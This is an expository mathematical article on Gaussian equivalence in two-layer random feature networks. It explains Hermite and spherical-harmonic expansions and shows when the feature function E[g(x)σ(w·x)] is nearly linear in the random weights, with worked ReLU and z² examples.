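# Gaussian equivalence of hidden-layer features in randomly initialised networks: when feature functions are linear in the initial weights

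## Two-layer networks with random initial weights

Gaussian equivalence is a principle in the mathematical theory of neural networks. Under certain conditions, a theorist can replace the outputs of a network's hidden neurons with Gaussian random variables that have the same mean and covariance, and still get the right training and test errors when the network and the data set are large. This greatly simplifies the analysis, because hidden neurons are nonlinear and their outputs depend on one another in complicated ways, whereas Gaussian variables are well understood. Much of the reasoning behind the principle rests on the claim that if you multiply the output of a single neuron with random weights by some function of the input and average over inputs, the result is close to a linear function of those weights. The claim is true in some settings and false in others, and nearly all the work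 on it concerns one small kind of network.

### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns

f(x) = Σ_j θ_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to p.

Each of the p terms is a hidden neuron. Neuron j has its own vector w_j of d input weights. It forms the weighted sum w_j·x and passes that number through a nonlinear function σ, the activation. Common choices are ReLU, which is max(z, 0), and the S-shaped function tanh. The output weight θ_j then sets how much the neuron contributes to the prediction. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) describes two-layer networks as the simplest models in deep learning theory and among the most popular. (They are a long way from the networks behind commercial AI systems, which stack many layers.)

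Before training, the w_j are independent random vectors. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws them uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) draws them from N(0, I/d), so each vector has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d. For large d the choice hardly matters, because the squared length of the Gaussian vector has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is about 0.014 at d = 10,000.

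Ordinary training adjusts both the w_j and the θ_j. The random feature model leaves the w_j at their random starting values and fits only the θ_j. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) traces it to Rahimi and Recht, who introduced it in 2007 as a way to approximate kernel methods with less computation. These methods predict from a measure of similarity between inputs. Here the similarity of x and x′ is the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over random w, and p random neurons give a sample estimate of that average.

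Keeping the hidden weights at their random initial values leaves out an important part of how neural networks learn, because the hidden layer never adapts to the data. But the prediction is then linear in every trained parameter, which makes the model easier to analyse. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) therefore treats the network as a linear model with inputs σ(w_1·x), …, σ(w_p·x). The model is still nonlinear in x and in the w_j.

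To fit the output weights, take n training examples (x_i, y_i) and choose the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖².

The loss ℓ measures how poorly the prediction f(x_i) fits the label y_i. The other term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large output weights, with strength set by the constant λ > 0. With the squared loss ½(y − f)², this is ridge regression, and the best θ has an explicit formula. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, used this formula to compute the exact test error in the limit of large n, p and d. For classification with labels +1 and −1, a usual choice is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), for which there is no explicit formula. Hu and Lu point out that the random-matrix calculations behind the ridge regression results are hard to extend to such losses. The standard tools that can handle these losses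 require Gaussian features, which is a large part of the motivation for Gaussian equivalence.

The usual theory also assumes that the inputs are standard Gaussian, so the d coordinates of x are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Real data are very different, but the assumption is convenient because it makes w·x a standard Gaussian variable for any w of length 1.

### Random directions in high dimension

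Two independent, uniformly random unit vectors w and w′ in d dimensions have an overlap w·w′, the cosine of the angle between them, whose magnitude is typically about 1/√d. Because a uniformly random direction has no preferred axis, we can rotate the coordinates so that w′ points along the first axis without changing the distribution of w. The overlap is then the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates of w add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same mean, so the mean squared overlap is exactly 1/d.

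The typical overlap is therefore 0.1 at d = 100 and 0.01 at d = 10,000, which correspond to angles of about 84 degrees and 89.4 degrees. In high dimension, the weight vectors of random neurons are nearly perpendicular.

For standard Gaussian x, the covariance between w·x and w′·x is exactly the overlap w·w′, so two different neurons receive nearly independent weighted sums. The same effect occurs in deeper layers of random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with many layers of equal width. In these networks, the covariance between the weighted sums of two different neurons is typically at most of order one over the square root of the width, while the variance of a single neuron's weighted sum does not shrink as the width grows.

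Although each overlap between neurons is small, together they are not necessarily negligible. A neuron's squared overlaps with the other p − 1 neurons add up to about p/d. If there are as many neurons as input dimensions, this sum is about 1, however large d is.

### Splitting an activation into Hermite parts

Since w·x is a standard Gaussian variable, call it G, a neuron's output is σ(G). The useful way to ask how nonlinear σ is, then, is to ask how far σ(G) is from a linear function of G *on average*, with each value of G counting in proportion to its Gaussian probability. Hermite polynomials are the tool for this. The first four, scaled so that each has mean square 1, are

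He_0(z) = 1, He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, He_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

The odd-looking corrections have a purpose. G² has mean 1, so it overlaps with the constant function; subtracting 1 removes the overlap, and dividing by √2 brings the variance to 1. In general the mean of He_k(G)He_l(G) is 1 when k = l and 0 otherwise. Any reasonable activation then has an expansion

σ(z) = μ_0 + μ_1 z + μ_2 He_2(z) + μ_3 He_3(z) + …, where μ_k = E[σ(G)He_k(G)].

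The Hermite coefficients μ_k of σ give the sizes of its constant, linear, quadratic and higher parts. These parts are uncorrelated, so E[σ(G)²] = μ_0² + μ_1² + μ_2² + …. Wu and colleagues note that cutting off the Hermite series of σ at a given degree leaves the best polynomial approximation of that degree in mean squared error. So μ_0 + μ_1 z is the best straight-line fit to σ under Gaussian inputs, and it generally differs from the tangent line at zero.

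Often the only thing that matters about the remaining parts is their total size, μ_*, defined by

μ_*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ_0² − μ_1².

For example, the activation enters Mei and Montanari's formula for the test error on a linear target only through μ_1 and μ_*. Notation varies between papers. Hu and Lu write μ_2 instead of μ_*, and Wu and colleagues scale the polynomials to have leading coefficient 1, which multiplies the k-th coefficient by √(k!).

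For ReLU the integrals are elementary:

- μ_0 is the mean of max(G, 0), which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.
- μ_1 is the mean of G·max(G, 0). Only the positive half of the Gaussian contributes, so this is half the variance of G, or 0.5.
- μ_2 comes to 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282.
- E[σ(G)²] is 1/2, for the same reason as μ_1, so μ_*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091 and μ_* ≈ 0.301.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) gives the full Hermite series of ReLU, in which every odd-degree term except the linear one is zero. This is because ReLU is the sum of an odd function, z/2, and an even function, |z|/2, a decomposition given by Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) in *Beyond ReLU*. Each Hermite polynomial has the same parity as its degree, so z/2 supplies the linear term and |z|/2 supplies all the others. There are infinitely many even terms, because a finite sum would be a polynomial and could not reproduce the kink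 in |z| at zero. The even terms' coefficients shrink only like k^(−5/4), according to *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024).

Under Gaussian inputs, the variance of a ReLU neuron's output is about 0.341. The linear part supplies 73 per cent of this, the quadratic part 23 per cent, and all the higher degrees together about 3 per cent, so a linear function plus a smaller quadratic term approximates ReLU fairly well.

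The function tanh is odd, so its expansion contains only odd-degree parts, and its μ_* measures those of degree three and above. The square, σ(z) = z², is even, and its expansion is z² = 1 + √2 He_2(z), so μ_0 = 1, μ_2 = √2 and all other coefficients are zero. Since μ_1 = 0, the best straight-line fit to z² is a flat line, and keeping only the linear part of this activation leaves zero.

Hermite parts and overlaps meet in one formula, which Wu and colleagues use in a more general form. For two neurons with unit weight vectors w and w′, the covariance of their outputs over Gaussian inputs is

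μ_1² (w·w′) + μ_2² (w·w′)² + μ_3² (w·w′)³ + ….

Each extra degree adds another factor of the overlap to a term's contribution to the covariance. For ReLU at d = 100, where the typical overlap is 0.1, the linear part contributes 0.025 and the quadratic part about 0.0008. At d = 10,000 they contribute 0.0025 and 0.000008, so the ratio of the linear part to the quadratic part rises from roughly 30 to roughly 300. Two neurons share less of the activation's nonlinearity as d grows, although the activation itself does not change. Averages over inputs are nearly linear for the same reason.

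### Linear and quadratic scaling

A small quadratic contribution can still matter with enough neurons and data to detect it, so results in this area always include an assumption about how n and p grow with d. In linear scaling, n, p and d go to infinity while n/d and p/d approach positive constants. Mei and Montanari study this limit, as do Hu and Lu. In quadratic scaling, which Wen and colleagues study, n and p grow in proportion to d² instead.

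The power of two comes from the number of quadratic Hermite polynomials. With d input coordinates, there are d linear polynomials, one per coordinate, and d(d + 1)/2 quadratic ones, one for each product of two coordinates, including squares. For d = 100, that makes 100 linear polynomials and 5,050 quadratic ones. Two or three hundred examples are enough to learn something about the 100 linear coefficients, but far too few to learn much about the 5,050 quadratic ones. That starts to become possible with a few thousand examples.

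Loureiro (2024), in *Learning features with two-layer neural networks, one step at a time*, summarises a theorem by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari for the squared loss. If the inputs have no preferred direction, and n and p grow like d^κ, the random feature model can learn at best the part of the target function of degree κ or lower. When n and p grow linearly with d, it therefore learns a linear approximation to the target, however nonlinear the activation is. The rest of the target affects the fit much like noise.

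The values of d, p and n for a particular network do not determine which scaling it belongs to. In one simulation, Wen and colleagues use d = 50 with p = 1,250 neurons and n = 2,500 examples. These sizes are consistent with both quadratic scaling (p/d² = 0.5, n/d² = 1) and linear scaling (p/d = 25, n/d = 50). If the two limits predict different errors, only a simulation or an explicit error bound can show which prediction is closer to the true error at that size.

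### Averaging a neuron's output against a function

Training produces averages of neuron outputs all by itself. At the minimum of the ridge objective the derivative with respect to every θ_j is zero, and for a differentiable loss this rearranges to

θ_j = (1/λ) · (1/n) Σ_i r_i σ(w_j·x_i).

The residual r_i on example i is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For the squared loss, this is the label minus the prediction, and for the logistic loss, it is the label times the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. For both losses, a trained output weight is 1/λ times the training-set average of the neuron's output multiplied by the residual.

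If we replace the residual with a general function g of the input, and the training set with the whole distribution of inputs, the average becomes E_x[g(x)σ(w·x)]. We average over x with w held fixed, which Wu and colleagues call a "quenched" average, a term from physics. The result is one number for each w, so it is random when w is random. Actual residuals are more complicated because they depend on all the hidden weights through the fitted prediction. A simpler question is how the average depends on the neuron's initial weights when g is fixed in advance, without reference to the neuron.

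## What the linearity assumption says

For a fixed function g of the input, call this average the feature function of g:

φ_g(w) = E_x[g(x)σ(w·x)].

The value φ_g(w) measures how closely a neuron with weights w tracks g. If g is the target function, a large value means the neuron is useful for predicting the target. If g is the learned predictor f, φ_f(w) measures how much the predictor already overlaps with that neuron. Because φ_g is always linear in g, the feature function of the squared-loss residual y − f is φ_y(w) − φ_f(w). The linearity assumption is that φ_g(w) is also linear in w, which is not guaranteed.

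The same object appears under other names. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, write it as J_A(w), where A indexes a function in an orthonormal set. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, work with the operator that maps g, a function of the input, to φ_g, a function of the weights.

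For Gaussian inputs and w of length 1, the Hermite expansion gives some feature functions exactly. Let u and v be unit vectors.

- If g(x) = u·x, then φ_g(w) = μ_1 (w·u), which is linear in w.
- If g(x) = He_2(u·x), then φ_g(w) = μ_2 (w·u)², which is not.
- If g(x) = σ(v·x), the output of another neuron, then φ_g(w) is μ_0² plus the covariance of the two neurons' outputs, which is a power series in the overlap w·v.

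A learned predictor is a weighted sum of neurons, so its feature function is a weighted sum of expressions like the last one.

### Three claims

Theories of random networks rely on three claims that are easy to run together:

- (a) φ_g(w) is close to a linear function of w, c + b·w, where the number c and the vector b depend on g but not on w.
- (b) φ_g(w) is approximately a Gaussian variable over the random draw of w.
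- (c) The random feature model has the same training and test errors, in the high-dimensional limit, as its Gaussian equivalent model.

In (a), "close" has to mean that the mean squared error of the linear approximation is small compared with the variance of φ_g(w) over random w. For ReLU and g(x) = u·x, the standard deviation of φ_g(w) is 0.5/√d, or 0.005 at d = 10,000. An approximation with a root-mean-square error of 0.005 would then be no more accurate than replacing φ_g(w) with its mean.

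Claim (b) follows from (a) when the weights are Gaussian. If w is drawn from N(0, I/d), then b·w is a sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is exactly Gaussian with variance ‖b‖²/d. Adding a constant shifts the mean, and adding a relatively small error changes the distribution only slightly. If w is uniform on the unit sphere, b·w is only approximately Gaussian, but the difference is minor in high dimension. For example, the standardised fourth moment of b·w is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.94 at d = 100, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

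The distribution of the weights matters. Suppose that each coordinate of w is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and that b points along the first axis. Then b·w is linear in w but takes only two values. With weights like these, (b) also requires b to be spread over many coordinates, so that the central limit theorem applies.

Claim (c) is about the whole trained model. In Wen and colleagues' version, the Gaussian variables must match the joint mean and covariance of the hidden neurons' outputs and the signal that generates the labels. Otherwise the surrogate could have realistic features with the wrong relation to the labels. Proving (c) requires more than (a) or (b), because the trained output weights depend on all the neurons and examples at once.

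Errors can also match when the distributions differ. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues with labels that depend on a single input direction, the fitted predictor's outputs on test data are visibly non-Gaussian. The Gaussian equivalent model still gives the right test error if both the training loss and the test loss are quadratic, but fails if either is not. A quadratic test loss depends only on means and covariances, so the difference in shape does not affect it.

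The phrase "Gaussian equivalence" has several meanings in the literature, as Kanazawa (2026) notes in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, and does not always refer to (c). Some authors mean that the covariance matrix of the features has the same limiting eigenvalue spectrum as that of a Gaussian surrogate. Others mean that the errors match, or that a few weighted sums of features are jointly Gaussian. The result about spectra is older, and Kanazawa traces its precursors to work on kernel matrices by El Karoui in 2010 and by Cheng and Singer in 2013. Cheng and Singer showed that the limiting spectrum depends on the kernel function only through its linear coefficient and its total variance. But Hu and Lu point out that, outside ridge regression, training and test errors are not simple functions of the singular values and vectors of the feature matrix, so a theorem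 about spectra does not establish (c).

### Gaussian but not linear

Claim (b) does not imply (a), and the activation σ(z) = z² gives a clean counterexample. Its feature functions are quadratic forms,

φ_g(w) = w·Bw,

where B is the d × d matrix with entries E_x[g(x)x_i x_k]. Take w from N(0, I/d) and compare two choices of g, both with mean square 1.

In the concentrated case, g depends on one coordinate: g(x) = He_2(x_1). Then B has rank one, and φ_g(w) = √2 w_1².

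In the spread-out case, g(x) = (1/√d) Σ_i s_i He_2(x_i), where half of the signs s_i are +1 and half are −1. Then B has full rank, its eigenvalues all have absolute value √(2/d), and φ_g(w) = √(2/d) Σ_i s_i w_i².

Both feature functions have variance 4/d². Neither has a linear part, because replacing w by −w leaves w·Bw unchanged. Each function is therefore uncorrelated with every coordinate of w, and its best linear fit is a constant. Both fail claim (a) to the same degree.

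Their distributions are very different, though. The concentrated one is a multiple of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard Gaussian. It is never negative, and about 68 per cent of draws fall below its mean. The spread-out one adds up d independent terms of equal size, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian. We can measure the distance from a Gaussian by the excess kurtosis, which is the standardised fourth moment minus 3. For a general B with eigenvalues β_i, it comes to

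12 Σ_i β_i⁴ / (Σ_i β_i²)².

The excess kurtosis is 12 in the concentrated case, whatever the dimension, and 12/d in the spread-out case, or 0.12 at d = 100. The quadratic form is nearly Gaussian when its largest eigenvalue is small compared with √(Σ_i β_i²). High rank alone is not enough, because one large eigenvalue among many tiny ones still gives an excess kurtosis near 12.

Wen and colleagues draw the same contrast with the roles of w and x exchanged, using quadratic target functions of a Gaussian input. The target and the fitted predictor are jointly Gaussian in the limit if the largest eigenvalue of the target's matrix vanishes as d grows, but the fitted predictor keeps a chi-squared component if the target is He_2(u·x).

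So a bell-shaped histogram of φ_g(w_j) over many neurons is weak evidence for linearity. A better test is to regress φ_g(w) on w and measure the fraction of variance explained, or to compare φ_g(w) with φ_g(−w). Under (a), the two values lie on opposite sides of the mean at about the same distance. In the example above, they are equal.

A stronger Gaussian assumption does force linearity. If φ_g(w) and all the coordinates of w are *jointly* Gaussian, then the conditional mean of φ_g(w) given w is a linear function of w plus a constant. Since w determines φ_g(w), this conditional mean is φ_g(w) itself, so φ_g(w) is linear in w up to a constant. The spread-out quadratic form is close to Gaussian by itself, and w is exactly Gaussian, but they are not jointly Gaussian.

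### Random weights and random inputs

A neuron's output σ(w·x) depends on two random vectors, the weights w and the input x, and we can average over either. Averaging products of outputs over w gives the similarity between inputs that kernel methods use, while averaging them over x gives a similarity between neurons. Mei and colleagues place parallel conditions on both averages.

The feature function belongs to what we can call the weight view: x is averaged out and w is random. The Gaussian equivalent model comes from the input view, which holds the initial weights fixed and lets x vary. For w of length 1, write

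σ(w·x) = μ_0 + μ_1 w·x + r(w·x),

where the remainder r contains the quadratic and higher Hermite parts, so it is uncorrelated with w·x and has standard deviation μ_*. Nothing is approximate yet. Kanazawa notes the parallel with the Bussgang decomposition, which signal-processing engineers have used since the 1950s. The approximation is to replace r by noise that has nothing to do with x:

σ(w_j·x) → μ_0 + μ_1 w_j·x + μ_* z_j,

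with an independent standard Gaussian z_j for each neuron and each example. This is the surrogate that Hu and Lu call the linear Gaussian model.

The surrogate approximates a single neuron poorly. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero half of the time and is never negative, whereas its surrogate, 0.399 + 0.5 w·x + 0.301 z, is negative about a quarter of the time. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) notes that the features are not Gaussian even when the weighted sums w_j·x are. The surrogate is meant for sums over many neurons, such as the network's prediction. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) describes the Gaussianity of such sums as a central limit theorem for weakly correlated variables. This theorem requires that the trained weights do not align too much with the weights that generate the features.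 *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) proves the result rigorously, under checkable conditions on the activation and the weight matrices.

The two views meet if we multiply the exact decomposition by g(x) and average over x:

φ_g(w) = μ_0 E[g(x)] + μ_1 w·E[g(x)x] + E[g(x)r(w·x)].

The first two terms are the linear function in claim (a), with b = μ_1 E[g(x)x]. If r were independent noise, the last term would be zero and φ_g would be exactly linear. Since r is a function of x, the last term depends on how strongly g correlates with the nonlinear part of a typical random neuron. How small it is in high dimension has to be calculated. For g(x) = He_2(u·x), the first two terms vanish, leaving only the last.

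The input view turns the network into a noisy linear model with Gaussian features, so theorists use it to compute training and test errors. The weight view suits questions about individual neurons. If we ignore the finite size of the training set and the dependence of the residual on w_j, a trained output weight θ_j is 1/λ times the residual's feature function at w_j. In a gradient step on the hidden weights, the downhill direction for w_j is θ_j times the gradient of the residual's feature function at w_j. If that function is c + b·w, its gradient is b for every neuron, so all the weight vectors move along the same line and the matrix of updates has rank one. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) studies a first gradient step whose update matrix is approximately rank one, which happens when μ_1 is not zero.

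In the Bayesian theory of Göring and colleagues, the log-probability of a neuron's trained weights contains the feature function of the target minus that of the average predictor. In the theory's infinite-width limit, the predictor depends on feature functions only through the averages E_w[J_A(w)J_B(w)], which exist even if the functions are neither linear nor Gaussian.

Some theories assume Gaussianity without linearity. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study networks whose hidden weights are trained. They treat the error on each training example as a function of all the weights that is random because of the input and the label noise, and replace it with a Gaussian process of the same mean and covariance. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian.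 The covariance of this process involves the target's feature function, which is a function of the overlap w·u when the target depends on u·x. They allow that function to be nonlinear. They report that the resulting theory describes actual networks well in simulations, although the replacement is an approximation.

### Claims with similar names

The best-known Gaussian result about random networks is the Gaussian process limit, which concerns the output of a very wide network before training. *Lecture notes* (2026) derives it as follows. For any fixed, finite set of inputs, each neuron's weighted sums w_j·x are jointly Gaussian because they are linear in Gaussian weights. The network's output is a sum over p independent neurons, each multiplied by an independent random output weight with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at these inputs become jointly Gaussian as p grows.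 In deeper networks, the argument repeats layer by layer. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes an untrained wide network as a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, with a covariance that depends only on the architecture, the activation and the statistics of the initial weights.

Claim (b) and the Gaussian process limit both concern randomness in the weights, but claim (b) is about one neuron averaged over many inputs, while the limit is about many neurons at a few inputs. The limit needs large p, holds even for d = 1, and implies nothing about the shape of φ_g. For example, the average over inputs of g times an untrained network's output is Σ_j θ_j φ_g(w_j). With independent random θ_j and suitable scaling, this sum becomes Gaussian as p grows, even if every φ_g(w_j) is chi-squared.

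The name "Gaussian equivalence" is now also used for the Gaussian process limit of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. In *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, Bassetti and De Palma (2026) prove that as the number of channels (filters) in each hidden layer goes to infinity, any fixed number of channels converges to independent copies of a Gaussian process. The weights can have any distribution with mean zero and enough finite moments, and the inputs range over a fixed bounded set. For convergence at finitely many inputs, the last layer's weights need slightly more than two finite moments. For convergence of the whole random function, the proof requires more finite moments than the input has numbers, which is 3,072 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. The theorem applies from the second layer onward, because first-layer sums run over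 a fixed number of input channels and so generally stay non-Gaussian when the weights are non-Gaussian. The result concerns untrained networks and does not cover training or test errors.

Lazy training is linear in a different variable. In very wide networks with suitable scaling and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent moves each weight so little that the network stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) states that the outputs are then linear in the updates to the parameters, "but not usually their inputs". Claim (a) compares different random starting points, which in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to one another, and is a much stronger demand on φ_g than linearity in small changes. Consider (u·w)² near a starting point w_0. For a small change Δ,

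(u·(w_0 + Δ))² ≈ (u·w_0)² + 2(u·w_0)(u·Δ).

This is linear in Δ, but the slope depends on w_0 and is positive for some neurons and negative for others. Under (a), every neuron has the same slope b. The difference is clear in the random feature model, which trains only the output weights and therefore exactly equals its Taylor expansion in those weights at any width. This holds even with the activation z², whose feature functions have no linear part.

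A third claim is that weight matrices stay close to Gaussian during training. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) examines this claim, and settling it requires measurements of trained networks. Even if it is true, (a) remains open, because the claim concerns the distribution of w and not the function φ_g. In the z² example, the weights are exactly Gaussian but the feature function is quadratic.

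## Why the feature function is nearly linear in high dimension

The exact decomposition of a neuron's output makes φ_g(w) a linear function of w plus a leftover term, E[g(x)r(w·x)]. For most choices of g, the leftover is small when d is large, because a random neuron's output is nearly uncorrelated with the nonlinear part of any particular function. To calculate how small, we split both σ and g into parts by polynomial degree. We assume for now that x ~ N(0, I_d) and that w is uniform on the unit sphere.

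### Only equal degrees interact

We expand g in Hermite polynomials in d variables, which are products of the one-variable polynomials, such as x_1x_2, He_2(x_3) or x_1He_2(x_3). The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors. Any g with a finite mean square is a sum g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + …, where g_k collects the terms of degree k. Each product has mean square 1, and different products are uncorrelated, so E[g²] is the sum of the E[g_k²].

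The neuron's output is Σ_k μ_k He_k(w·x), and He_k(w·x) consists entirely of products of degree k. In two dimensions, for example,

He_2(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) = w_1² He_2(x_1) + w_2² He_2(x_2) + √2 w_1w_2 x_1x_2.

This identity holds only when w has length 1, because the constant on the left is −1/√2, while the constants on the right add up to −(w_1² + w_2²)/√2. Wen and colleagues give the version for every k and d.

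Since products of different degrees are uncorrelated, the degree-k part of the neuron interacts only with g_k:

φ_g(w) = Σ_k μ_k E[g_k(x)He_k(w·x)].

Written out, this is

φ_g(w) = μ_0 E[g] + μ_1 β·w + μ_2 w·Bw + μ_3 T_3(w, w, w) + …,

with β = E[g(x)x] and B = E[g(x)(xxᵀ − I)]/√2. T_3 is an array with three indices that multiplies triples of coordinates of w, and higher degrees work the same way. (For g with mean zero, B is the matrix from the earlier z² example divided by √2. The missing factor is now in μ_2.) The scaling makes ‖β‖² equal to E[g_1²], and the sum of the squared entries of B, written ‖B‖², equal to E[g_2²].

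If g is smooth, integration by parts gives β = E[∇g(x)], the average gradient of g, and B = E[∇²g(x)]/√2, its average Hessian up to a constant factor. The expansion then looks like a Taylor series in w, except that the derivatives are averaged over all inputs instead of evaluated at one point. The expansion also holds when neither g nor σ is smooth, so it applies to ReLU.

### The variance of each degree

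The coordinates of w have mean square 1/d and are uncorrelated, so the linear part of φ_g has variance μ_1²‖β‖²/d over random w.

For the quadratic part we need averages of products of four coordinates. On the unit sphere, E[w_i⁴] = 3/(d(d + 2)) and E[w_i²w_j²] = 1/(d(d + 2)) for i ≠ j. Adding up the terms of (w·Bw)² and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance of the quadratic part:

μ_2² · 2(‖B‖² − tr(B)²/d) / (d(d + 2)).

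The trace appears because a multiple of the identity matrix contributes only a constant, since w·w = 1. If the trace term is small, the variance is about 2μ_2²‖B‖²/d², which is smaller than the linear term's variance by a further factor of order d.

In general, the degree-k part of φ_g has variance of about k! μ_k² E[g_k²]/d^k. A coordinate of w is typically about 1/√d, so a product of k coordinates is about d^(−k/2). Loureiro gives this intuition for dropping the higher-degree terms.

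Some functions break this rule in a harmless way. Take a unit vector u and

g(x) = (u·x)(‖x‖² − d − 2)/√(2(d + 2)).

This function has mean square 1 and contains only products of degree three, so we might expect a cubic feature function with variance of order 1/d³. But the calculation gives

φ_g(w) = μ_3 √(3/(d + 2)) (w·u),

which is linear in w and has variance 3μ_3²/(d(d + 2)). The function g is u·x multiplied by the fluctuation of ‖x‖² around a constant, and a neuron with random weights responds to it much as it would to a weak linear function. The complication disappears if every input has the same length.

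### Inputs on a sphere

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, take x uniform on the sphere of radius √d. This makes the algebra exact and is only a small change from the Gaussian case, because a standard Gaussian vector in high dimension has length close to √d.

On the sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of Hermite polynomials. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) defines a spherical harmonic of degree k as the restriction to the sphere of a polynomial whose terms all have degree k and whose Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives in each coordinate) is zero. For example, x_1, x_1x_2 and x_1² − x_2² qualify, but x_1² does not because its Laplacian is 2. Let M_k be the number of independent harmonics of degree k. M_1 = d, M_2 = (d + 2)(d − 1)/2, and for larger k, M_k is roughly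 d^k/k!. At d = 100, M_2 is 5,049, one fewer than the number of quadratic Hermite polynomials, because x_1² + … + x_d² is constant on the sphere.

Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, study the map from g to φ_g under an older name, the Funk transform. A classical result, the Funk–Hecke theorem, describes what the map does to harmonics. If g is a spherical harmonic of degree k, then

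φ_g(w) = λ_k g(√d w).

The feature function is the same harmonic, evaluated at the weights and multiplied by a number λ_k. This number depends on σ, d and k, but is the same for all harmonics of degree k. For a general g, which is a sum of harmonic parts g_k,

φ_g(w) = Σ_k λ_k g_k(√d w).

So the linear part of φ_g comes from the linear part of g and from nothing else. The variance of φ_g over random w is the sum of λ_k² E[g_k²] over k ≥ 1, as the calculation by Ghorbani and colleagues shows. They also show that λ_k²M_k approaches μ_k² as d grows, so each degree contributes about

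μ_k² E[g_k²]/M_k.

Counting dimensions explains this formula. The degree-k part of a neuron is a vector of squared length about μ_k² in a space of M_k dimensions. A random neuron favours no direction in that space, so the average squared projection onto the direction of g_k is a fraction 1/M_k of the squared length. At d = 100, this fraction is 1/100 for the linear part and 1/5,049 for the quadratic part.

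M_k does not decrease as k grows, so we can bound all the nonlinear degrees together. Up to corrections that vanish for large d, the ratio of nonlinear to linear variance in φ_g is at most

(2/d) · (μ_*²/μ_1²) · (E[g_2²] + E[g_3²] + …)/E[g_1²].

For ReLU, μ_*²/μ_1² is about 0.36, so if the linear and nonlinear parts of g have equal variance, the nonlinear part contributes at most about 0.7 per cent of the variance of φ_g at d = 100. The bound does not assume smoothness, so it also applies to labels that jump between +1 and −1.

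The shrinking λ_k also affects training. Vempala and Wilmes run gradient descent on the output weights alone, so each step depends on the feature function of the current residual. They prove that for sigmoid neurons, odd, bounded targets and a large enough network, gradient descent removes the low-degree parts of the residual much faster than the high-degree ones. The ratio of the speeds for degree k and a higher degree l grows at least as fast as a power of d whose exponent is proportional to l − k.

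### An example with ReLU

Let σ be ReLU, let the inputs be Gaussian again, and take

g(x) = x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/√2.

The linear and quadratic parts of g both have variance 1. Here β is the first unit vector, B has a single nonzero entry equal to 1, and there are no higher terms, so

φ_g(w) = 0.5 w_1 + 0.282 w_1².

The two terms are uncorrelated over random w because w_1³ has mean zero. Their standard deviations follow from the variance formulas:

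| d | Standard deviation of linear part | Standard deviation of quadratic part | Linear share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.035 | 95.4% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0039 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.00004 | 99.994% |

For large d, a linear fit misses about 2/(πd) of the variance. At d = 100 this is only about 0.6 per cent, but the standard deviation of the quadratic part is still about 8 per cent of that of the linear part.

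Half of g is quadratic, yet hardly any of φ_g is. The approximation says nothing about whether g itself is close to linear.

With ReLU, only the even part of g can make φ_g nonlinear. Since ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2 and the even piece |w·x|/2 averages to zero against any odd g,

φ_g(w) = ½ w·E[g(x)x] for odd g.

For ReLU and an odd g, the feature function is exactly linear in every dimension, for any input distribution that gives x and −x the same probability. For instance, the labels sign(x_1) have the feature function 0.399 w_1 under Gaussian inputs. Because tanh is odd, the even part of g has no effect on its feature function. The first possible nonlinear term is cubic, with variance of about 6μ_3²E[g_3²]/d³, so tanh feature functions approach linearity faster than those of ReLU when g has a linear part.

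### Activations without a linear part

The ratio of nonlinear to linear variance has μ_1² in the denominator, so the argument collapses if μ_1 = 0. This is the case for z², |z| and every other even activation. With σ(z) = z² and the same g as in the ReLU example,

φ_g(w) = √2 w_1².

The graph is a parabola in w_1, and the linear part of g contributes nothing to it. Increasing d makes the parabola's typical values smaller but does not make it straighter.

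A small bias fixes this. The activation (z + b)² has μ_1 = 2b and μ_2 = √2, so in the same example the linear part has variance 4b²/d and the quadratic part about 4/d². These are equal at b = 1/√d. For d = 100, that is b = 0.1, and at b = 1 the linear part accounts for 99 per cent of the variance.

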